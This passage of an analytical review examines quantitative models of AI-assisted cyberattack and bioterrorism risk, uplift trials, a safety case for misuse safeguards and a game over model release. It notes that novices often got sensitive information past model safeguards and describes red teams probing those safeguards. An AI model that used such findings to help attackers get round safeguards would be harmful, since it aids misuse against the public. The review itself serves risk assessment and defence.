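The team did look for one kind of switching, in which AI lets attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims. To do this, they modelled both ransomware and sabotage twice, once with small targets and once with large ones.

For ransomware, it found no clear sign of this. The estimated number of attackers rose for small firms and barely changed for large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially between the October 2025 level and saturation. But successful attacks on large sites rose by less than those on small sites.

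This is a weak test because the two models in each pair are separate. Adding an attacker to the large-target model does not remove that attacker from the small-target model. For example, suppose 100 groups each cause $1 million of damage a year by attacking small firms, and ten other groups each cause $0.5 million by attacking large firms. AI then raises the damage per group at large firms to $2 million but does not change it at small firms.

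| After AI | Small firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | $100m | $20m | $120m |
| 50 groups move to large firms | $50m | $120m | $170m |
| Experts add 50 groups to large firms but remove none from small | $100m | $120m | $220m |

If 50 groups move, experts who ignore the move will underestimate the total, while those who foresee it but estimate each scenario separately will overestimate it. A correct estimate requires tracking one pool of attackers across both models and working out where they would go.

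Murray and colleagues also point out that if nobody currently carries out some type of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the new number without a baseline. The method is therefore least informative about attacks that AI makes possible for the first time.

### Bayesian networks

The nine models are simple Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked conditional probabilities. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second depends on the first. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes richer networks to help companies and governments decide when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. It uses phishing as a case study.

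The main advantage is that evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. In the example with the good or poor AI assistant, seeing the attacker pass the first stage raises the probability that the assistant is good from 0.5 to 0.9. SaferAI's simpler networks give the overall chance of success but cannot be used to make such inferences about individual tactics.

A network could also represent path switching if it had an arrow from the defence to the attacker's choice of path. Without that arrow, it would keep the old split between paths after a new defence was added. In the earlier 70/30 example, this error made a defence look three times as effective as it was. Adding the arrow lets the split change, but experts still have to supply the new figures because the network does not derive them from the attackers' goals.

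The number of such judgements also grows quickly. If the attacker's choice depends on four other nodes with three possible states each, experts need to describe the choice in 3⁴ = 81 situations. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer fairly narrow questions.

They prefer Bayesian networks to three alternatives. Labels such as "high" and "medium" are subjective and too coarse to track small changes in AI capability. Fault trees have a static structure, so they are hard to update as AI systems change. Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw uncertain values at random, usually need established historical data. The last objection seems weak, since SaferAI's team ran Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network using ranges from experts.

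Jackson and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their choice. Data on AI-enabled attacks is often missing, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to increase demand for their products. A network also goes out of date unless someone regularly revises both its structure and its numbers. Revising the structure matters when attackers switch methods, because new evidence can change the probability of a path in the network but cannot add a missing path. Among the tests they suggest is whether a network would have predicted new incidents from the information available beforehand, which a network that missed a change of method would fail.

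### A model of computer worms

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that destroy or lock data. They concluded that developing an unusually powerful exploit is much harder than the other stages. They then asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop one within three months. For each of five classes of attacker, their model multiplies the probability that the class is able to launch such a worm by the probability that at least one member would be willing to. It combines the results into the probability of at least one attack in a year and multiplies that by the damage.

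Estimating ability and willingness separately shows how much a single bottleneck can matter. Suppose a class of attackers is 90% likely to include someone willing to attack, but only 1% likely to be able to. The chance of an attack is then 0.9%. If AI raises the chance that they are able to 30%, the chance of an attack rises to 27%, with no change in willingness. Some historical evidence supports this. Individual hackers regularly launched large worm attacks until about 2005, when better security put such attacks beyond most of them.

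Under the model, this capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti also asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk directly. The median expert's probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to 15%. Only 21 people answered, so these figures are rough.

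The model stops at the first attack because that attack would change what follows. It might inspire imitators or frighten defenders into improving their security. Stopping there avoids the mistake of applying the same probabilities to every later attack, but it leaves those attacks out of the total. Like SaferAI's models, it does not calculate which attack a newly capable hacker would prefer, so it omits anyone who would use the new exploit for spying or theft.

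### Capability since the estimates

AI has advanced a great deal since both groups collected their estimates. When GovAI ran its survey, between July 2025 and January 2026, leading AI systems were good at finding software flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. Halstead and Righetti report that early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, did so 181 times. The survey's median forecasts for when AI would have the capability in the worm scenario fell between 2029 and 2032. By mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti thought it was hard to rule out that a freely available version of Mythos without safeguards would already provide that capability.

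SaferAI's results for October 2025 therefore describe much weaker AI than attackers may have now. Because the models are tied to benchmark scores, an analyst can enter a newer system's scores without consulting the experts again. But the scale ends at the hardest task in each benchmark, so two systems that can complete every task get the same risk estimate, even if one is much more capable than the other.

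The estimates also assume the defences of 2025, so an analyst who enters a 2026 benchmark score into SaferAI's models accounts for attackers' newer AI but not for any change in defences since then. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Halstead and Righetti expect AI of this kind to favour attackers for the first few weeks or months, while users are still installing the fixes, and consider the longer-term effect unclear.

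## Estimates of AI-assisted bioterrorism risk

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so analysts have no successful attacks from which to estimate how much AI adds to that risk. They rely instead on stage-by-stage models, surveys of specialists, and trials that measure how much AI helps beginners with biology. The trials measure ability, but the risk also depends on how many people would try, how long they would keep trying, and whether they would prefer another weapon.

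### GovAI's six factors

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to convert test results into estimates of risk, such as how much more likely an epidemic would become if a trial found that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory project. The report covers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

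The model multiplies six factors. These are the central values without AI help:

| Factor | Main sources | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | Earlier estimates, a survey, error rates in other skilled work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
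| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | Past plots, other crimes, a survey | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | Past plots, rates of other rare violence, a survey | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | Mostly conversations with experts | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | Natural epidemics | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

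Multiplying the first five rows gives an annual probability of 0.12% for the PhDs, 0.03% for the science graduates and 0.01% for everyone else, or 0.16% in total. Righetti's headline figure is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. It differs slightly from the 0.16% total because it comes from a simulation that draws each factor from a range.

The main AI scenario assumes that a trial finds the 10-point gain in laboratory success and that a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The estimated number of capable people then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual probability rises to about 1.0% (with a range from 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Those are medians of the simulations. The averages would be higher because a few very large epidemics stretch the upper tail.

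Righetti thinks there is good evidence on the number of people and the severity of epidemics, but poor evidence on laboratory success, intent and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own figures. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had already read his reasoning and numbers, so their rough agreement with him is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would be. Some of the reviewers' ranges also did not overlap.

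### Intent, effort and choice of weapon

Righetti does not hold intent fixed. He doubles the share of capable people who would try, for science graduates and for others, on the grounds that more people might attempt an attack if they knew that AI made success much likelier. He leaves the PhDs' rate alone. Redoing the multiplication with his central values shows how much the doubling matters:

| Annual probability of an epidemic | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
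|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| AI raises ability only | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.10% | 0.69% |
| AI raises ability and intent | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |

Nearly half of the increase comes from the assumption about intent, which has not been measured directly. The doubling may also count some people twice. One source for the original rate was a set of past plots, for which Righetti asked whether the attacker would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon *if they could have*. A rate based on that question already includes some people who lacked only the ability. The other sources, such as the rate of attempts to assassinate US presidents, do not have this problem.

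Righetti is more worried about underestimating the risk than overestimating it. In his model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. He warns that ignoring such interactions could produce "a large underestimate of the total risk".

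For effort, however, the model uses the same estimate of persistence with and without AI. Of people who put in at least a month, it estimates that 32% last three months, 16% last six and 8% last a year. Righetti drew on terrorist case studies and the forecasting survey for these figures, and checked them against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He suggests that most would-be attackers give up early, plausibly because easier methods exist.

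The fixed curve can bias the estimate in either direction. The estimate could be too low because the model ignores the possibility that seeing an AI assistant solve problems might encourage attackers to continue for longer. It could be too high because the scenario adds the full 10-point gain from a three-month trial to the graduates' success rate, although only about a third of attackers are estimated to last three months. If only that third benefited, the success rate would rise by about 3 points, unless those who continued for longer gained much more than 10.

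The report's scope fixes the choice of weapon, though Righetti discusses others. He describes his result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI because it omits states, larger groups and other kinds of attack. That is reasonable for the total, but less clear for the *increase* due to AI, because some of the people who take up this weapon would otherwise have used another.

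### The 2025 forecasting study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The forecasters then gave new probabilities for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives the experts' medians:

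| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do the key laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would have to keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the major economies would require certain laboratory suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures together to remove about nine tenths of the increase.

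The question did not hold intent, effort or choice of pathogen constant. Forecasters gave one number for an outcome, so they could allow for new recruits, greater persistence or a change of plan. An attack would still count if the attackers switched to another pathogen, but not if they switched to explosives. The institute's summary does not divide the estimates into these components or discuss substitution, so a reader cannot tell whether the fivefold rise reflects more attackers, more capable ones or both. Nor can a reader tell whether an expert who answered 0.4% considered how attackers would respond to the safeguards or simply assumed that the safeguards worked.

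OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, although most respondents had expected this to happen after 2030. The 1.5% figure cannot be treated as the experts' current estimate of the risk, because someone who thinks a result is years away will see its early arrival as a sign that AI is advancing quickly in general, and will raise the forecast for that reason too. A later survey by the same institute, with a different panel and a slightly broader definition of the outbreak, again produced a median of 0.3%.

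### More recruits or the same old weapons

Both studies need an assumption about people who become able to use a harder weapon, and that assumption can be wrong in two opposite ways. In an invented example, 100 people a year plan an attack. Ten of them can use the harder of two weapons, and two of those ten choose it. With AI, 50 of the 100 can use it.

| What the able people do | Attacks with the harder weapon |
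|---|---|
| Before AI: 20% of 10 choose it | 2 |
| The same 20% choose it | 10 |
| The newly able keep to the simpler weapon | 2 |
| Better odds persuade 50% to choose it | 25 |

Multiplying the number of able people by a fixed rate of intent gives the second row. This overstates the risk if people who gain the ability prefer the weapons they already know, and understates it if the new capability attracts them. Because every row has 100 attacks in total, the added harm is the harm done with the harder weapon minus the harm those attacks would have done with the simpler one. A model of the harder weapon alone doesn't subtract the second amount. This matters little if the harder weapon can cause an epidemic, but if the two weapons do similar harm, the subtraction could cancel most of the apparent increase.

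Historical cases give reasons to take both errors seriously. Terrorists have mostly kept to familiar weapons, and Righetti mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make biological weapons before switching to a chemical one. But he also notes that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity, and then went ahead. A few people unusually determined to kill on a large scale could matter more than the typical attacker, and we can learn little about them from records of typical attackers.

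### What the uplift trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

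The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely interpretation, and a tenfold one is very hard to reconcile with the data.

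AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is a reason to be cautious about the forecast that safeguards would bring the risk almost back to its original level.

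Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts of the Active Site trial and found that the gap between the two results was partly due to the models often giving wrong advice. The more obvious explanation is that laboratory work needs hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot teach well. The distinction matters for forecasting because better models remove bad advice but may do little about a lack of hands-on skill. The 5.2% result comes from AI that is now well over a year old, and the paper also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This does not by itself show that novices would finish the work, but it weakens the case for applying the old result to newer models.

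For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the Active Site result. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

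The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. Their median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the risk only about doubled despite a fivefold difference in success rates. One reason is that the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and AI help for novices would not affect every source of outbreaks equally. If novices accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, multiplying their share of the risk by five and leaving the rest unchanged would give exactly 0.7%. Nobody in the survey supplied such a split, and forecasters could also have reached 0.7% by expecting other stages to stop most of the newly skilled novices.

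### An attacker without the trial's rules

Participants in the Active Site trial chose their own methods and could attempt each task as often as they liked. But the researchers set the goals, blocked email and messaging, forbade study outside the sessions and ended the trial after eight weeks. A real attacker could ask a friend or pay someone for help, study at night, drop a goal that was going badly or continue for another year.

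How much another year would help depends on why people failed. Suppose 5% of people succeed in eight weeks. If everyone has the same independent 5% chance in each eight-week period, 26% will have succeeded after six periods. If instead 5% of people have the aptitude and the others never will, the figure will still be 5%. The trial's results are consistent with both cases. The figure could also exceed 26% if people learn from their mistakes. But Righetti estimates that only 8% of the attackers who put in a month would last a year, so longer effort would raise the success rate of only a small minority.

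Help from other people could matter more. Suppose an attack has three stages, and each of three people has a 0.9 chance of passing a different stage but only a 0.1 chance at each of the other two. Working alone, each has a 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 chance of completing all three. If each takes the stage they are good at, the group's chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. In a trial that tested novices in isolation, each of the three would almost certainly fail.

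Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing. Participants were also paid to attend, and 128 of the 153 came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, which is more diligence than most would-be attackers seem to show.

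Righetti, a senior author of the trial, accepts in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. The Active Site trial directly addressed only whether a novice can use AI to do laboratory work they otherwise could not. Studying teams of experts working on something new would require a different and much harder study. He also points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. Of those who had it, 40% never uploaded an image, although images can help a model work out why an experiment failed.

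### Whether the remaining stages hold

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics argued that chatbots could not give attackers any knowledge that a search engine didn't already offer. Results on computer tasks have made that argument outdated, but a second one has held up better. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out that getting information is usually an early stage of an attack. The attacker still needs equipment, materials, specialist training and a way to cause harm, and they found no study connecting better information to success at those later stages. They ask researchers to analyse the whole chain, as Righetti's model later attempted to do.

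Because of the bottleneck effect, perfect information can at most double the risk from an attacker who already has an even chance of passing the information stage. But that limit holds only if the later stages stay as hard. An AI system that helps with troubleshooting or planning affects those stages directly, and an attacker who saves months on the first stage can spend that time on the later ones. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's figure without AI help is three times that, which is still small. In his AI scenario it grows elevenfold, and the disagreement is about whether that could happen. A lack of testing at a stage is not evidence that the stage will stop an attacker or that AI will remove it.

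The attacker might also choose a path with easier stages. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so biosecurity specialists may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience. If they are right, a barrier on the hardest path is weak evidence about the risk of biological attacks in general, though it may still be strong evidence about the risk of an epidemic. Righetti reports that terrorist attacks with biological weapons killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, and doubts that most alternatives to an epidemic could kill on a comparable scale. An attacker who takes an easier path may therefore be more likely to succeed but do far less harm.

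## AI misuse models in which the attacker responds

The models in the last two sections let AI change how many people attack and how often they succeed, but none of them includes an attacker's response to a new defence. Three other published models cover part of that response. Google DeepMind's framework estimates the resources needed for each stage of an attack, which shows where AI would save attackers the most. An example safety case for misuse safeguards estimates how far attackers get before they run out of time. *The Oracle's Gambit* is a game in which the attacker chooses each move knowing how far the defender has got.

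### The price of each stage

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a sharp fall in the cost of attacks. Some stages of an attack take months of expert work that only well-funded groups can pay for. If AI does that work cheaply, many more people can afford the attack.

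The Google DeepMind team compares its method to measuring inflation. The method would track how the cost of a basket of typical attacks changes as AI improves. The team chose the attacks using intelligence on past incidents, including more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It settled on seven types, among them phishing, malware and denial of service, and divided them into the same seven stages.

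To find the expensive stages, ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated what it would take a colleague of median skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The team converted working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called any stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost a bottleneck.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
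|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final goal | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Remote control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These averages are fragile. One attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

As with targeted investment, the savings depend on which stage is made cheaper. For an attack that costs $100,000 and has these shares, halving the cost of preparing the tools would save $18,000, while making installation free would save only $3,000. When a model multiplies stage probabilities, perfecting a stage that succeeds one time in ten makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed. Here the stage costs are added, so eliminating the cost of even the most expensive stage would still leave 64% of the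 bill. The number of extra attacks would then depend on how many people can spend $64,000 but not $100,000, which the framework does not estimate.

The framework also fixes the attacker's plan in advance. It identifies the stage where AI would help most, but it does not model attackers choosing to use AI there or spending the savings on another stage. An attacker who saved $18,000 on tools might research the target more thoroughly and succeed more often, though the framework would record only the lower cost of the original attack.

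A price index with a fixed basket overstates the cost of living because shoppers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap. A fixed basket of attacks would overstate attackers' costs for the same reason. Suppose attackers are split evenly between two types of attack that cost $100,000 each, and AI cuts the cost of the first to $40,000. With a fixed basket, the average cost falls by 30%, to $70,000. If everyone switches to the first type, it falls by 60%. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating their basket, but updates can record a switch only after it has begun.

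The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that covered the bottlenecks. It solved 11, and the team concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster rather than giving them new abilities. That result is out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it on, one of which required 32 steps. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several organisations building harder benchmarks.

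Scores on harder tests would still need to be converted into costs. Solving a challenge shows that AI can do a task, but the saving from using AI depends on how long a person would have taken and how much checking the AI's work requires. AISI estimates how long an expert would take to do each of its narrower cyber tasks, which is closer to a cost than a pass rate is.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives similar advice without the prices. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model has capabilities that specialists believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. Developers can then focus on preventing the model from helping anyone overcome those obstacles.

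This is sensible, but an attacker may switch to a path with a different bottleneck. The Forum reduces this problem by telling developers to consider several capabilities together and to revise their threat models as attackers try new techniques. Developers still have to judge which path attackers would try next.

### How long attackers keep trying

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. Tests can show that safeguards slow misuse, but a developer also needs to know whether they slow it enough. The paper uses an "uplift model" to answer that question.

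Its inputs are:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, *a* | Threat specialists |
| Damage per success, *D* | Threat specialists |
| How long attackers keep trying, *f(t)* | Threat specialists |
| Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Threat specialists |
| Chance of success after time *t* with an unprotected assistant | Threat specialists, using capability tests |
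| Requests made per day, *Q* | Threat specialists, using capability tests |
| Extra time that safeguards add to *r* requests, *E(r)* | Red team |

For any version of the assistant, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who give up at different times. The model's output, the uplift, is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The paper's printed equation for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which must be a slip, since the uplift could then never be positive.

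Safeguards enter by delaying progress. Without them, r requests take r/Q days. With them, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, and the attacker then has the same chance of success as before:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In an invented example, attackers give up after one, three or six months. With safeguards, progress that would have taken the first month takes three months, and progress that would have taken the first three months takes six.

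| Time spent | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 5.3% | 1.5% |

With ten attempts a year and damage of 100 per success, the annual risk is 11 with no assistant, 53 with an assistant that has no safeguards, and 15 with safeguards in place. The safeguards cut the uplift from 42 to 4.

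Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false", though they say that a developer can make all of them conservative:

- Attackers need at least two weeks to succeed.
- A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards make attackers slower but do not change which requests they make or in what order.
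- Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

A conservative developer might, for example, enter the highest plausible number of attempts. The authors warn that doing this everywhere could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

The second assumption limits how attackers can respond. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the paper, describes the model as estimating how far safeguards "dissuade" misuse. In the equations, however, safeguards make more attackers run out of time but never dissuade anyone from starting. If safeguards would stop some attackers from trying at all, the model overstates the risk.

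The opposite error could be larger. Suppose the assistant's early help encourages people to persist, so that 30% give up after one month, 30% after three and 40% after six. The average chance of success with safeguards rises from 1.5% to 2.7%, and the uplift rises from 4 to 16. If the prospect of AI help also doubles the number of attempts, the uplift is 43, slightly more than the original estimate for an assistant with no safeguards.

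The fifth assumption rules out a simple form of path switching. If safeguards were so strong that even six months of effort gave only a 1% chance of success and shorter attempts always failed, the average success rate would fall to 0.2% and the annual risk to 2, which is 9 below the risk with no assistant. The risk falls this far because the model assumes attackers keep using an assistant that wastes their time. Real attackers would go back to their other methods, and the risk would return to 11. A developer could correct for this by using the higher of the success rates with and without the assistant for each length of time. That would still miss an attacker who used the assistant for some requests and other sources for the rest.

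The red team provides the adaptation missing from the equations. Its members choose the order of requests, change their approach when one fails, and are paid more if they succeed. Their work is meant to continue after release, when many more people will be testing the safeguards. The estimate of extra time therefore comes from people trying to reduce that time, unlike a stage probability, which a specialist provides once.

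If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where the safeguards failed suddenly and completely, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attempts are slow. But the simulation kept the rate of attempts unchanged. Attackers who heard about the failure and started at once would shorten the delay.

The safety case also covers only one pathway to harm and relies on experts to confirm that the assistant could not add much risk through any other. Where there are many pathways, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing one that is especially easy or close to legitimate work, because attackers who cannot get help with that one probably cannot get help with the rest. This accounts for attackers who switch pathways better than adding up separate estimates would, as long as the safeguards are at least as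 strong on the untested pathways.

### A game over the release of a model

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, give the attacker more choices. They ask whether an AI company should release a powerful new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both sides.

The company moves first by choosing how long defenders will have the model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 one-week rounds. In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, build a fix, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and develop a working attack, or can wait for the fix and learn about the flaw from it.

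Whenever the attacker uses a working attack, the damage is proportional to the share of users without the fix. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The company's payoff is the defender's result, including a small deduction for each action the defender takes, minus a penalty for every week the company keeps the model from the attacker. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backward from the last round, as in the earlier decision trees, except that the two sides move simultaneously and may randomise their moves.

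The weekly chances of success come from a panel of five specialists, all simulated by GPT-5.1. The panel read benchmark results and other evidence about five AI models, then estimated each model's chance of completing each step. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of developing a working attack rose the most, from 0.14 to 0.26 a week.

A step with a weekly chance of 0.25 takes four weeks on average, so the panel's estimates imply the following times for a single flaw if each side works on nothing else and the attacker does not wait for the fix:

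| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships the fix after | Who is first on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, partly because the defender has more steps to complete. The defender moves ahead if only it gets the better model.

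In the full game with two flaws, the company does best by giving defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. It also reduces the defender's losses by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that no user has fixed. The company loses an assumed 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 units in total, so the net gain is 2.28 units.

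The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks, and real software has far more than two flaws. The authors also had no public data on what delay costs a company, so they tried a range of costs and chose one for which an intermediate window is best.

An embargo is also never the better choice in the game, because reserving the model for defenders for all 48 weeks costs the company as much as withholding it from everyone and leaves the defender at least as well off. An embargo would have an advantage only if defenders' access could go wrong, for example through a leak, and the game excludes that possibility.

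The attacker in the game can switch, in a limited way, between learning from a released fix and discovering the flaw independently. At the game's main settings, changing how quickly the attacker can learn from a fix has little effect on the outcome, because the two routes are close substitutes. A model with only one route would have made a defence against that route look much more valuable.

### What the upper bound covers

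Landolt and colleagues can calculate a single value for the game because they assume that both sides can see everything, including each other's progress, that the two sides' payoffs are directly opposed, and that the game ends after a fixed number of rounds. The game therefore covers one release, and each model's abilities stay constant throughout.

The paper treats the harm in its game as an upper bound because of the second assumption, that the attacker wants only to cause damage and pays nothing to attack. A real attacker has to consider costs and the risk of arrest, and would presumably attack less often. The committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment defended its worst-case models in a similar way.

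The first assumption, that the defender can see which flaw the attacker is working on, may instead make the game underestimate harm, as the authors acknowledge. It lets the defender fix that flaw first and choose when to ship the fix, which real defenders usually cannot do. The figure is an upper bound on the effect of different motives within the game, with its rates, moves and information held fixed. Real cyberattacks could exceed it, because a real attacker could hire more people, work on several flaws at once or use a kind of attack that the game leaves out.

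The fixed 24-week horizon matters for the same reason. During that time, the attacker stays one generation behind, and only the company can change that. But attackers can also get models from elsewhere. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of its tests, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. A comparable open model could therefore arrive before the 24 weeks (about five and a half months) end, though exclusive access would still help defenders until it did.

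The panel's estimates are another source of error. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested the method by asking simulated specialists to predict AI systems' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. For the two leading models they used as panellists, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the method can predict benchmark scores, but nobody can check its estimates of an attacker's weekly chance of success in the same way, because the true values are unknown.

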